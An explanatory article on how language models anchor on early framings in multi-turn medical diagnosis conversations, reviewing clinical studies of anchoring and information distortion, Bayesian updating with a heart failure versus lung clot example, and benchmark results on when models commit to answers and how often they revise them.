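# Anchoring on earlier framings in multi-turn conversations: how language models hold to a first interpretation, and how to measure and reduce it

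## What it means for a model to anchor on an earlier framing

Anchoring is the error of giving an early interpretation, or framing, of a problem more weight in the final answer than the full evidence warrants. In a conversation with a language model, the framing can come from the user, a document, or the model's own first reply. Most of the vocabulary comes from psychologists and doctors, who studied the same error in people for decades before chat models existed.

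For example, a doctor tells a chat model that a 75-year-old with known heart failure has arrived short of breath, and calls it a heart failure flare. The model agrees and suggests diuretics, drugs that drain excess fluid. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* (Westover, Westover and Bianchi, 2011) uses a very similar patient to show how doctors reason without certainty: a flare is the natural reading, but a pulmonary embolus (a blood clot lodged in the lung), pneumonia or a heart attack could also explain the symptoms. Over the next three messages, the doctor reports that one calf is swollen and tender, that BNP (a blood marker that usually rises in heart failure) is normal, and that the chest X-ray shows no fluid on the lungs. All three findings fit a clot better than a flare. If the model replies by raising the dose of diuretic and never mentions a clot, it has very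 probably anchored on the first message.

### What the model receives at each turn

A chat model reads the transcript afresh at every turn rather than remembering the conversation as a person would. According to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for programmers, each request is independent and stateless, so a developer who wants a conversation appends the model's last output to the input and resends everything. OpenAI also offers settings that append it automatically, but the model still receives the earlier text, and OpenAI charges for it as input each time. Claude models work the same way. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the input at each turn consists of all the previous history plus the new message, and the reply becomes part of the next input.

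So when the X-ray result arrives, the model reads the doctor's label, its own agreement with that label, its treatment advice and then the findings. Several passages now assert heart failure, but the later ones exist only because of the doctor's label. The transcript shows who wrote each message but not how well supported each statement was at the time, so a guess from the first turn looks much like a settled conclusion. Developers can also write the model's turns by hand, as Anthropic's *Working with messages* describes. This is useful in experiments, because researchers can plant a wrong early answer and watch what follows.

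Many current models write out hidden reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can sometimes carry over to later turns along with the visible replies. The interface for earlier Claude models strips it from the history, but newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, can build on it if the developer's code sends it back, as Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains. Old reasoning may include alternatives that the model considered and set aside, which would make it easier to correct a wrong diagnosis, or it may just be a longer argument for that diagnosis.

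Conversations also have a length limit. When a conversation nears it, Anthropic's servers can replace the earlier parts with a summary, and some chat interfaces drop the oldest messages first. A summary that kept "heart failure flare" but lost the normal BNP would make the framing harder to correct. Dropping the doctor's first message would remove the original label but leave the model's replies based on it.

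### From a wheel of fortune to a working diagnosis

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman gave the name anchoring to people's tendency to start a numerical estimate from an initial value and adjust it too little. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw a 10 and 45 in the group that saw a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

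A second experiment in the same article is closer to what happens in a chat. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 1 × 2 × 3 × ... × 8, and the other saw the same numbers in descending order. The median estimate was 512 in the ascending group and 2,250 in the descending group, while the correct answer is 40,320. The students made their own anchor from the first few multiplications instead of being given one, much as a model does when it commits to an answer in its first reply.

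The clinical use of the word differs because the anchor can be informative. A number from a wheel carries no information about Africa, so it should have no weight, and any difference between the two groups is error. A doctor's remark that the patient has heart failure is evidence and should not be ignored. In *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, Martínez and Martínez (2026) make a related complaint about experiments in which a patient suggests a diagnosis to a physician. The suggestion brings a particular disease to mind, and the physician may then look for support for it, which is a different process from failing to adjust away from an arbitrary value. A neutral anchor in a clinic would be something like "you are the 47th patient today". They add that an anchor can even help, since clinicians who start from the true base rate of a disease give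 better calibrated estimates.

Everyday medical usage of "anchoring" is looser. UCSF CODEX's *Primer 3*, a teaching text on diagnosis, puts anchoring and premature closure in a single table entry. Corrao and Argano (2022), in *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning*, define anchoring as latching onto one aspect of the first consultation and then refusing to change one's mind about its importance, which covers much of what others call confirmation bias. In work on models, it helps to reserve "anchoring" for the outcome, where an early framing has too much weight in the final judgement, and to use terms such as "premature closure" and "confirmation bias" for the processes that lead to it.

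**Premature closure** is settling on a conclusion before there is enough evidence and no longer looking for alternatives. The model in the example closes early if it recommends diuretics without asking about the patient's legs, recent surgery or long journeys. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) compared premature closure with a rival explanation by looking at how long students took. Students should spend less time on a case if they close early, and more if they are torn between two diagnoses.

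**Confirmation bias** is seeking or favouring evidence that supports a conclusion already held. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) also includes the habit of discrediting contrary evidence or explaining it away. Nickerson describes another version that involves no selective search, in which people consider how well a finding fits their favoured hypothesis but not how well it fits the alternative. For example, breathlessness fits heart failure very well, but it does little to tell heart failure from a clot in the lung, which it fits about equally well. Nickerson separates motivated forms of the bias, where people defend a belief that matters to them, from forms that appear when they have no stake in the answer. The unmotivated forms are safer to apply to a language model because they don't require assuming that the model wants to be right.

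**Information distortion** is narrower. It means judging a new finding to be more favourable to the leading hypothesis than it would seem without that hypothesis. Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996), in *The distortion of information during decisions*, found it both when they gave people a preference beforehand and when people developed one along the way. Researchers usually measure it by having one group rate each finding while holding a leading diagnosis, and a control group rate the same findings with no chance to form one. The difference between the ratings is the distortion. Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016), in *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, point out that a single rating scale cannot separate reading a finding as too favourable to the leading diagnosis from reading it as too unfavourable to its competitor.

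A model can distort evidence without choosing which evidence to look at. In the example, the doctor supplies every finding, and the model can still misjudge all of them. Premature closure can also occur without distortion, because a model that has stopped considering the question may never judge the later findings.

### How far the evidence should move the answer

To say that a framing got too much weight, one needs a standard for the right weight. Bayes' rule supplies it. The convenient form for a doctor uses odds, and the clinical primer *Likelihood ratios* writes it for a series of tests as:

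posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Here each likelihood ratio (LR) is the probability of the finding if the patient has a heart failure flare, divided by its probability if the patient has a clot. A ratio below 1 counts against heart failure. Suppose, for simplicity, that these are the only two possibilities, that the first message justifies odds of 4 to 1 for heart failure (a probability of 80 percent), and that the three later findings have ratios of 1/3, 1/4 and 1/2. These are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not clinical estimates.

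| Information so far | Likelihood ratio | Correct odds for heart failure | Correct probability | Probability if contrary evidence gets 0.4 of its weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message | – | 4 to 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Swollen, tender calf | 1/3 | 4 to 3 | 57% | 72% |
| Normal BNP | 1/4 | 1 to 3 | 25% | 60% |
| Clear chest X-ray | 1/2 | 1 to 6 | 14% | 53% |

The three ratios multiply to 1/24, which turns odds of 4 to 1 into odds of 1 to 6. Reversing the order of the findings changes the intermediate probabilities (now 67 percent, then 33) but not the final one, which is still 14 percent. Putting all the findings in the first message would also give 14 percent. This makes the rule useful for studying conversations. If a model reaches one diagnosis when the evidence arrives in a single message and another when the same evidence arrives piece by piece, at least one answer is wrong.

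Multiplying fixed ratios like this assumes that the findings are independent given the diagnosis. A normal BNP and a clear X-ray both reflect a lack of excess fluid, so a careful doctor would treat the pair as somewhat weaker evidence than the 1/8 used here. The order of the findings still shouldn't affect the conclusion, because their joint probability is the same whichever comes first.

The last column of the table describes an anchored reasoner. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so that, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* puts it, one can add the strength of the evidence to the strength of the belief. In base-2 logarithms the first message is worth 2 units in favour of heart failure and the three findings are worth about 4.6 units against it. Someone who counts only 0.4 of that contrary evidence subtracts 1.8 units instead. The odds come out at 4 × (1/24)^0.4, or about 1.1 to 1,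 and heart failure stays ahead at roughly 53 percent. This reasoner moves in the right direction after every finding, and could honestly claim to have taken each one into account. The diagnosis is still wrong. With these numbers, any weight below about 0.44 keeps heart failure in front. (How large the effect is in real models is a matter for experiment.)

To show that an earlier framing caused anchoring, a researcher has to show that the same findings would have moved the same reasoner further without that framing. Keeping a first diagnosis isn't proof, because the starting odds may have justified it. If the first message had justified odds of 96 to 1, the same three findings would correctly have left heart failure at 4 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* attributes any disagreement between people who agree on the likelihoods to their starting probabilities. Underweighting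 the evidence isn't proof either, because people also do it when nobody has suggested an answer beforehand. Tversky and Kahneman describe a problem in which one urn is two-thirds red balls, another is two-thirds white, and a draw from one of them gives 12 red and 8 white. The correct odds are 16 to 1 that the urn is mostly red, but people typically give much less extreme odds in problems like this.

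Ignoring the starting point is also a mistake. In an example from Westover and colleagues, a child with abdominal pain has an 11 percent prior probability of appendicitis, and a fever should raise that to 36 percent. They report that most physicians ignore the prior and answer about 56 percent, which is the share of appendicitis patients who have a fever.

A warranted revision is a change of answer that the new evidence justifies. If the doctor asks only for the more likely diagnosis, the model should switch to a clot only after the normal BNP result, because the calf finding alone leaves heart failure slightly more likely. Whether to order a scan is a separate question. A clot can kill, so the 43 percent chance of one after the calf finding is ample reason to order it.

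### Where the framing comes from, and how the model goes wrong

How much weight a model should give a framing depends on its source. A user who says "heart failure flare" may have examined the patient and may know things that never reach the transcript, so the model should give the label some weight beyond the facts stated with it. The same is true of a triage note or a referral letter. Martínez and Martínez observe that electronic health records display earlier diagnoses and triage labels prominently. If two later notes copied an earlier one, a model may mistake one opinion for three independent ones.

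The model's own first reply adds no new information about the patient. It depends only on the first message, so its likelihood ratio should be 1. A model that treated its earlier agreement as a new finding, with a ratio of 2 in favour of heart failure, would end at 25 percent instead of 14. For this double counting alone to keep heart failure as the leading diagnosis, the ratio would have to exceed 6, which would make the model's reply stronger evidence than any of the three findings. The commitment effect is the accuracy a model loses from having stated an early answer, beyond what it loses from having read the framing.

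A framing from any source can lead to errors at several points. The model may answer too early. In the example, its first answer was a sensible guess at 80 percent, but its mistake was to issue a treatment plan as if the question were settled. The model may then repeat that answer. The fourth reply restates the reasoning of the first, perhaps with a higher dose, and the BNP result has no visible effect on it. Researchers call this contextual inertia, a tendency to repeat earlier reasoning when new information should change it.

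The model may also use the new evidence but misread it. For example, it might say that obesity can lower BNP and that heart failure often makes legs swell. Both statements are true, which makes this failure hard to spot in any single reply. The final probability doesn't help much either, because a model that completely explains away the calf and the X-ray but gives the BNP full weight ends at even odds, only three percentage points from the reasoner who gave every finding 0.4 of its weight. To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to check how the model interprets each finding.

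## How an early diagnosis changes the way doctors read later findings

Medical researchers have studied how doctors interpret findings since at least the early 1990s, and their methods are as useful as their results for research on language models.

The best-known estimate of how often premature closure matters comes from a study of known errors. In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005) collected 100 diagnostic errors by internists (specialists in adult medicine) from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety of the cases involved injury, including 33 deaths. They reviewed the records, interviewed the doctors where possible, and listed every contributing factor. Seven cases were nobody's fault. The other 93 had 548 contributing factors, almost six each. Cognitive factors contributed to 74 percent of cases, and system problems such as poor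 communication to 65 percent. Premature closure was the most common single cause, while inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

A collection of diagnostic errors can't show how often doctors stop early and are right. Reviewers also usually know the true diagnosis, which makes it easy to spot when the doctor should have thought of it. In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* (Prakash, Bihari and colleagues, 2017), two assessors watched recordings of 25 newly qualified doctors handling 70 simulated emergencies. The assessors saw premature closure in 79 percent of sessions and anchoring in 76 percent, yet the doctors reached the correct diagnosis about 85 percent of the time. Anchoring was associated with slower diagnosis. Either closing early is often harmless in cases like these, or the assessors applied the labels too freely. The second possibility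 is a concern because Martínez and Martínez cite a study in which even experts on diagnostic error often disagreed about which biases a case contained.

### One line in a triage note

Field evidence on anchoring is scarce. Awanzo and Thompson (2025), in *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, found 16 articles on cognitive biases in critical care, only three of which reported on anchoring. The largest study comes from emergency departments, and its patients were much like the breathless patient in the earlier example.

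*Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) used records of 108,019 emergency visits to US Veterans Affairs facilities between 2011 and 2018. Every patient had diagnosed heart failure and was short of breath. Before the doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse recorded a reason for the visit. This was usually shortness of breath or something similar, but in 4.1 percent of visits the nurse also mentioned heart failure. The figures below compare visits in which a doctor read that mention with visits in which the same doctor didn't, adjusting for age, severity of heart failure, several risk factors for clots and other differences.

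| Outcome | Note mentions heart failure | Note doesn't | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for a clot in the lung | 8.8% | 13.4% | −4.6 points (−5.7 to −3.5) |
| Average time to that test, among those tested | 90.4 min | 74.9 min | +15.5 min (5.7 to 25.3) |
| BNP test, which checks for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% | +6.9 points (4.3 to 9.4) |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% | −0.15 points (−0.23 to −0.08) |
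| Clot diagnosed within 30 days, including in the department | 1.2% | 1.1% | +0.06 points (−0.23 to +0.36) |

The last row matters most because it shows that the 30-day rate of clots was nearly the same whether or not nurses had written "heart failure". Doctors would have been right to test patients with that label less if those patients were less likely to have a clot. But even at the end of the confidence interval most favourable to the doctors, patients with the label would have had only about a fifth fewer clots, while doctors tested them about a third less.

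The evidence that anchoring delays diagnosis is weaker than the evidence that it affects testing. In the raw counts, 43 patients with the label turned out to have a clot within 30 days, and doctors diagnosed two of them at the emergency visit. Among patients without the label, doctors diagnosed 231 of 1,081 at that visit. At that rate they would have diagnosed about nine of the 43, so the finding depends on roughly seven patients. Doctors also missed most clots at the first visit without the label, and Ly and colleagues think anchoring probably contributes little to delayed diagnosis compared with other causes. Their 30-day measure assumes that a missed clot keeps causing symptoms until someone finds it, and it would also count a clot that formed after the visit.

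Nobody assigned the labels at random. Patients with the label had more previous admissions for heart failure, and fewer of them had a fast heart rate, low oxygen or chronic lung disease. The adjustments account for these differences but not for what the records leave out, such as coughing up blood, a swollen leg, or a nurse's memory of the patient's last three flares. The patient may also have told both the nurse and the doctor that it was heart failure again, in which case the doctor may have anchored on the patient's words rather than the note. In their reply to critics, *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, Ly and Song (2023) agreed that controlled experiments would be useful.

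Test records also can't show what the doctor was thinking. If a chart has no test for a clot, the doctor may never have considered a clot, or may have considered one but misread the evidence.

### Measuring how doctors misread a finding

An early diagnosis can change what doctors report seeing. Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992), in *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, gave expert and novice radiologists films from normal patients and from patients with bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways. They invented clinical histories for the difficult films, with normal and abnormal histories appearing equally often with each kind of film. The histories affected both the radiologists' diagnoses and their ratings of which features were present on the films.

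*Believing is seeing* (LeBlanc, Brooks and Norman, 2002) also studied how a diagnostic hypothesis affects the way people interpret clinical features. In a related experiment, LeBlanc, Dore and colleagues asked students who had learned ten diagnoses to report every feature visible on new ECGs (tracings of the heart's electrical activity). Each tracing came with a tentative diagnosis, which was either correct or a plausible alternative. The suggestion strongly influenced which features the students reported. Telling them the only three possible diagnoses did not weaken the effect.

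This bias can occur even when the evidence is clear. In *Producing Biased Diagnoses With Unambiguous Stimuli*, Hannah and Brooks found a substantial bias in the laboratory with clear-cut items, explicit rules and no time pressure. Having participants judge how likely an item was to belong to a suggested category before classifying it was enough to produce the bias. Asking a reasoner "how likely is heart failure?" along the way to track its beliefs may therefore bias it toward that diagnosis.

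Wrong suggestions don't always mislead experts. *Cardiac examination and the effect of dual-processing instruction in a cardiopulmonary simulator* reports an experiment on 26 experienced cardiology fellows. They gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 81 percent when someone had suggested a wrong one and 74 percent when nobody had, a difference that was not statistically significant. The sample is too small to exclude a modest effect.

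None of these experiments measured how far each finding shifted the reader's belief. Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues (2012), in *Information Distortion in Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments*, did so with 102 physicians and a control group of 36. Nurek and Kostopoulou, who later reused two of the three cases, describe the steps in detail:

1. The physician reads a short introduction to a patient, including three findings that strongly favour one of two diagnoses. This is the "steer". In the breathlessness case, the two diagnoses are heart failure and chronic lung disease, and half of the physicians get a steer towards each.
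2. The physician marks which diagnosis seems more likely on a 21-point scale with "equally likely" in the middle.
3. Further findings arrive one at a time. They are neutral, meaning that they support both diagnoses equally. For each one, the physician marks how far that finding favours either diagnosis, and then updates the overall estimate.
4. The control group rates the same findings in random order and outside any case, so its members have no chance to form a leading diagnosis.
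5. The distortion is the physician's rating minus the average control rating, counted as positive when it leans towards the diagnosis that the physician currently favours.

Suppose the control group rates "tires easily" at 0.5 points towards heart failure. A physician who already favours heart failure and rates it at 2 points in that direction has distorted it by 1.5 points. So has a physician who favours lung disease and rates it at 1 point towards lung disease. Because some physicians are steered towards heart failure and others towards lung disease, a finding's real tilt towards one diagnosis can't be mistaken for bias.

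Kostopoulou and colleagues found significant distortion, averaging 1.04 points on a 21-point scale among physicians with over ten years in practice and 1.78 among the rest. These shifts are small, but they apply to findings that should have changed nothing, and physicians with a stronger belief in the leading diagnosis distorted more. A small error can therefore strengthen the belief that leads to the next one. A neutral finding has a likelihood ratio of 1. In the earlier heart failure example, a doctor who reads five neutral findings as each having a ratio of 1.2 in favour of heart failure goes from odds of 4 to 1 to about 10 to 1 without any evidence. Even if the doctor then weighed the swollen calf, normal BNP and clear X-ray perfectly, the probability of heart failure would be 29 percent instead of 14.

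In the last case, physicians saw findings that opposed the steer after the neutral ones. Of those who had first leaned toward the diagnosis the steer favored, 56 percent stayed with it. This figure alone doesn't prove an error, since the steer was real evidence too. A more telling result is that physicians who distorted findings more were more likely to stay (odds ratio 1.4), although the confidence interval of 1.03 to 1.79 nearly includes 1, which would mean no association.

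The procedure suits language models well, in one respect better than it suits doctors. A physician who has just worked through a case can't rate its findings afresh, so researchers either use a separate control group or bring the same physician back later, for example after a month. A model can serve as its own control without the wait, because it can rate a finding mid-conversation and then immediately rate it again in a new conversation containing only that finding. The ratings should be collected in a side copy of the conversation so that they don't become part of the model's later input. There is some evidence that rating findings changes doctors' reasoning. Nurek and Kostopoulou had 50 family physicians think aloud while using either the single scale or two separate scales, one per diagnosis. Both groups spoke in favor of the leading diagnosis equally often, but they differed in how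 much they spoke against its competitor.

Nurek, Kostopoulou and Vadillo (2016), in *The Role of Predecisional Information Distortion in Misdiagnosis*, let 148 family physicians choose which findings to see, which the 2012 study had not done. Each physician read a brief description of a patient and picked either a common, harmless diagnosis or a rare, serious one. They then clicked buttons to reveal findings, rated each finding against both diagnoses, and stopped when they felt ready. The available findings could not rule out the serious disease and warranted a referral to a specialist.

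Physicians' first diagnosis strongly predicted their final one (odds ratio 4.78), and distortion statistically accounted for the whole link. Physicians who began with the harmless diagnosis read the findings as supporting it, and those readings predicted their final answer. Of those who ended with the harmless diagnosis, 70 percent did not refer the patient, compared with 3 percent of those who ended with the serious one. The two groups looked up similar numbers of findings, so stopping sooner doesn't seem to explain the error. After the first step, the analysis is correlational. A physician who thinks the serious disease is very rare might, for that reason, both choose the harmless one and discount the warning signs.

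A doctor's initial confidence seems to matter as well. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (2022), physicians who were more certain of their first diagnosis saw more support for it in the findings, requested fewer findings and changed their minds less often. In one experiment, some physicians received a list of suggested diagnoses. Those whose list omitted the most likely diagnosis changed their own more often than those whose list included it, but neither group differed detectably from physicians who had no list.

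### Less time after an early distraction

A single misleading detail can lead doctors to a wrong diagnosis. In *Misleading one detail*, a survey built on ten clinical cases, doctors gave a wrong diagnosis 90 percent of the time when the case contained one misleading detail and 30 percent of the time when it didn't. This difference doesn't show how the detail misled them. It might have stopped them from thinking further, or left them undecided between two diagnoses until they picked the wrong one.

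Al Essa and colleagues used reading time to tell these apart. They gave 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates 12 cases based on real patients with confirmed diagnoses. Each case had three versions: one with no distractor, one with a salient distracting finding at the beginning, and one with that finding at the end. Each student read all 12 cases once, four in each version. In one case, a heavy drinker with abdominal pain and an irregular liver has cirrhosis. The distracting finding is that he had an operation for prostate cancer five years ago, which could tempt students to conclude wrongly that the cancer has come back.

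The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens. The researchers divided the time spent on each screen by its number of words, so that longer text didn't count as slower thinking.

| Measure | No distractor | Distractor at the beginning | Distractor at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Errors that match the distractor (0 to 1) | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
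| Seconds per word, whole case | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Seconds per word, physical examination | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

Al Essa and colleagues describe the rise in distractor-related errors as around 60 percent, but by their own figures these errors more than doubled.

Students read faster when the distractor came early. They spent 11 percent less time per word on the whole case and 16 percent less on the physical examination, which came after the distractor and included some of the findings that should have made them doubt the diagnosis it suggested. A student weighing recurrent cancer against cirrhosis should have slowed down at the irregular liver, so the faster reading fits premature closure and counts against the idea that competing diagnoses caused the errors.

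Premature closure can't explain much of the harm done by the late distractor, because the students had read nearly everything else before they saw it, and it did not reliably shorten reading time. Yet it produced almost as many matching errors as the early one, and the difference in accuracy between the two placements was not statistically significant. A vivid detail can evidently mislead wherever it appears in a case, so a test of anchoring needs to show that it misleads *more* when it comes first. This experiment wasn't precise enough to show that for accuracy.

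There are other reasons for caution. Al Essa and colleagues accept that students might also read faster because they are only looking for support for their first idea, which would be confirmation bias. The instructions told students to work as quickly as possible and that "the first impression is often correct", which encouraged them to settle on a diagnosis early. Accuracy was 27 percent even without a distractor, so many students may not have known enough to recover from a wrong first idea.

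### Separating anchoring from confirmation bias

Faster reading can result from either premature closure or confirmation bias, and a wrong final diagnosis is even less useful for distinguishing them. Martínez and Martínez make this criticism of vignette studies (experiments with written cases) in general, but they focus on one by Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues, one of those in which the patient suggests a diagnosis. They accept that the suggestion influenced the physicians' decisions. But the researchers hadn't recorded what the physicians suspected before the patient spoke, so the results can't show which of the two biases was responsible.

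One proposed experiment uses a 2 × 2 design. The first factor is whether the early cue is neutral (an administrative detail, such as which clinic referred the patient) or relevant (such as a suggested diagnosis). The second is whether physicians write down their own hypotheses before or after they see the cue. A fifth group gets no cue.

| | Hypotheses before the cue | Hypotheses after the cue |
|---|---|---|
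| **Neutral cue** | Can an arbitrary detail move an existing judgement? | Can it shape a judgement that is still forming? |
| **Suggested diagnosis** | Does the suggestion displace the physician's own idea? | Does it become the physician's idea? |

Any difference between the group that saw a neutral cue and the group that saw no cue would be anchoring in the strict sense, because a neutral cue has no content to confirm. To detect confirmation bias, Martínez and Martínez want researchers to record the physician's steps as well as the answer. A physician who orders only tests that could support the suggested diagnosis, and none that could rule out the alternatives, is directly showing confirmation bias. They also suggest timing responses, and think a long deliberation that leaves the diagnosis unchanged may mean that the physician is working to justify it. But Al Essa and colleagues take a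 short deliberation as a sign of premature closure, so response time alone is weak evidence.

The proposal includes no new data, and in the neutral half of its design it is unclear which wrong diagnosis to look for. A high number can raise a numerical estimate, but "referred from clinic B" doesn't point towards a clot or heart failure. Asking physicians for a probability and using a number as the neutral cue would help. The half with suggested diagnoses is closer to what happens in a conversation with a model, but the four groups alone can't show whether a physician gave the suggestion itself too much weight or misread the later findings because of it. Telling these apart requires the finding-by-finding ratings that Kostopoulou and colleagues used. If the later ratings match the control group's but the final answer still leans towards the suggestion, the physician either gave the suggestion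 too much weight or failed to use findings that they read correctly.

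## Answering before the evidence is in

Even a sensible first guess can do harm if the model commits to it before seeing the findings that decide the case. The amount of harm depends on how early models commit and how often they correct themselves once they have seen the rest.

### A case told one piece at a time

In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both. Their benchmark, MINT, has 1,035 multiple-choice diagnosis questions from five medical datasets, 600 of them from MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of US licensing exams. A language model split each case into pieces, called shards, that are revealed one per turn. A shard might contain the patient's age and sex, the main complaint, the examination or the laboratory results. The average case has about nine turns. Joining the shards back into a single message lowered accuracy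 by only 0.8 points on average, so the splitting lost little information.

Eleven models took the test in two conditions. In the question-first condition, the model receives the question and answer options before any information about the patient. At every turn it must wait, answer or change an earlier answer, and it is instructed to wait if the information is insufficient. In the question-last condition, the same shards arrive in the same order but the question comes at the end, so the model answers once.

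Many models answered before they had seen the whole case. In versions of the cases that ran from 4 to 16 turns, GPT-5-mini gave over 55 percent of its first answers within the first two turns. Some models answered before reading anything about the patient. The rate of these answers, or "guess rate," was 3.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 5.9 percent for GPT-5-mini and 99.9 percent for Med42-70B, a model fine-tuned for medicine. Models that waited longer had first-answer accuracy closer to their single-turn baseline, which is their accuracy with the whole case in one message. In the nine-turn cases, Claude first answered at turn 6.5 on average and scored 6 points below its baseline. GPT-5-mini answered at turn 3.7 and scored 16 points below, and Med42-70B answered at turn 1 and scored 50 points below.

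The table gives the MedQA results. The recovery rate is the share of wrong first answers that the model has corrected by the last turn, calculated here from the revision rates that Fang and colleagues report.

| Model | Single-turn baseline | First answer | Last answer | Recovery rate | Never answered | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 85% | 0.8% | 95.0% |
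| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0% | 61.4% | 88.8% | 80% | 0.2% | 86.0% |
| o4-mini | 95.3% | 76.3% | 93.6% | 80% | 1.3% | 94.8% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 56% | 0.0% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 93.2% | 50% | 21.7% | 91.2% |
| Med42-v2-8B | 72.5% | 38.7% | 48.9% | 32% | 1.8% | 62.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 46.5% | 31.1% | 29.4% | 26% | 0.3% | 39.0% |
| MedGemma-27B | 78.3% | 73.1% | 76.4% | 24% | 50.3% | 75.6% |
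| Qwen3-4B | 63.8% | 53.0% | 58.8% | 22% | 8.5% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.3% | 36.2% | 29.8% | 15% | 27.2% | 50.2% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 67.9% | 31.8% | 32.4% | 3% | 11.8% | 57.0% |

Putting the question last brought most models close to their single-turn baseline. Across all models and datasets, question-last accuracy was 20.1 points higher than first-answer accuracy, and Fang and colleagues report gains of up to 62.6 points. This comparison overstates the method's benefit because the first answers were based on partial information and the question-last answers on the whole case. The largest gain came from Med42-70B on 99 dermatology cases, and this model had almost always answered before seeing any evidence.

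Comparing the question-last answer with the last answer in the question-first condition is fairer, because by then the model has the same evidence in both. GPT-5-mini shows no real difference (95.0 against 94.8 percent), and GPT-OSS-20B did slightly better with the question first. Med42-70B ended 11 points lower with the question first, Qwen2.5-3B 20 points lower and MedGemma-1.5-4B 25 points lower. These gaps seem to come from early answers that the models never corrected. They aren't a clean measure of the commitment effect, since knowing the question in advance may also change how a model reads each shard. Real users usually say what they want to know at the start, and Fang and colleagues describe the question-last condition as an analytic control, not a realistic way to deploy a model.

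### How often models correct a wrong first answer

On MedQA, GPT-5-mini's first answer was wrong in 23.5 percent of the cases it answered. It later corrected 85 percent of these errors (20.0 percent of answered cases), but it also changed a right answer to a wrong one in 1.7 percent of cases. Its final accuracy was therefore 94.8 percent (76.5 + 20.0 − 1.7).

Claude Sonnet 4.6 corrected 6.2 points out of 12.3, or about half. That rate is much lower, but Claude also had less room to improve, because it gets 5.9 percent of cases wrong even when it reads them whole. If all of those cases were among its wrong first answers, it could correct at most about 52 percent of them. Its rate is also based on only about 58 wrong first answers, compared with about 140 for GPT-5-mini.

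Of the 11 models, MedGemma-1.5-4B is the clearest example of one that answers early and keeps its answer. Its first answer was wrong in 68.2 percent of cases. It would have got more than half of those right if it had been given the whole case at once, but it corrected only 3 percent of them.

A high recovery rate isn't enough, because a model can reach one by changing its answers often. OLMo-2-7B recovered 26 percent of its wrong first answers, but it changed its answer in 93 percent of cases and lost 62 percent of its correct first answers. Its final accuracy was lower than its first-answer accuracy.

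Fang and colleagues summarise revision differently. They report that commercial models turn wrong answers into right ones up to 10.6 times as often as the reverse. The 10.6 is in fact the average of the seven ratios that exist for these models, which range from 4.7 to 23.2. In the other eight combinations of model and dataset, the model lost no right answers, so there is nothing to divide by. The larger problem is that the ratio depends on how many first answers were wrong:

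ratio of good to bad revisions = (w × r) / ((1 − w) × d)

Here w is the share of first answers that are wrong, r is the recovery rate and d is the share of right first answers that the model later drops. Suppose two models both correct half of their wrong answers and drop 5 percent of their right ones. If one starts with 20 percent wrong, it makes good revisions on 10 percent of questions and bad ones on 4 percent, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. If the other starts with 60 percent wrong, it makes good revisions on 30 percent and bad ones on 2 percent, a ratio of 15 to 1. The second model's ratio is six times as high only because more of its first answers are wrong. In the MedQA results, GPT-5-mini and Claude have similar ratios (11.8 and 10.3) despite recovery rates of 85 and 50 percent.

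Abstentions also distort the scores, because the accuracy figures cover only the cases a model answered, so leaving a case unanswered doesn't lower them. In the question-first condition, Claude never answered 21.7 percent of the MedQA cases, so it was right in about 73 percent of all cases, compared with 89 percent when the question came last. MedGemma-27B left half the cases unanswered and was right in 38 percent of the total, although its reported accuracy is 76.4 percent. The instructions don't tell the model how many messages to expect, so a model that waits for more information may not have answered when the case ends.

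### Do laboratory results trigger answers?

Fang and colleagues also tested whether some kinds of evidence make models answer sooner. They took MedQA cases that include laboratory results, fixed the length at ten turns, and put the results at turn 2, 5 or 10. GPT-5-mini gave its first answer on the same turn as the results in 75.0 percent of cases when they came at turn 2, 13.9 percent at turn 5 and 8.3 percent at turn 10. For diseases where diagnosis depends heavily on laboratory evidence, such as infections and blood disorders, the turn 2 figure was 88.0 percent.

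Part of this contrast arises because GPT-5-mini has usually answered before turn 10, so few conversations are left in which it could give a first answer. A better comparison would be how often it answers at turn 2 when that turn contains something else. The sample may also be small, since 27, 5 and 3 cases out of 36 would give exactly these three percentages.

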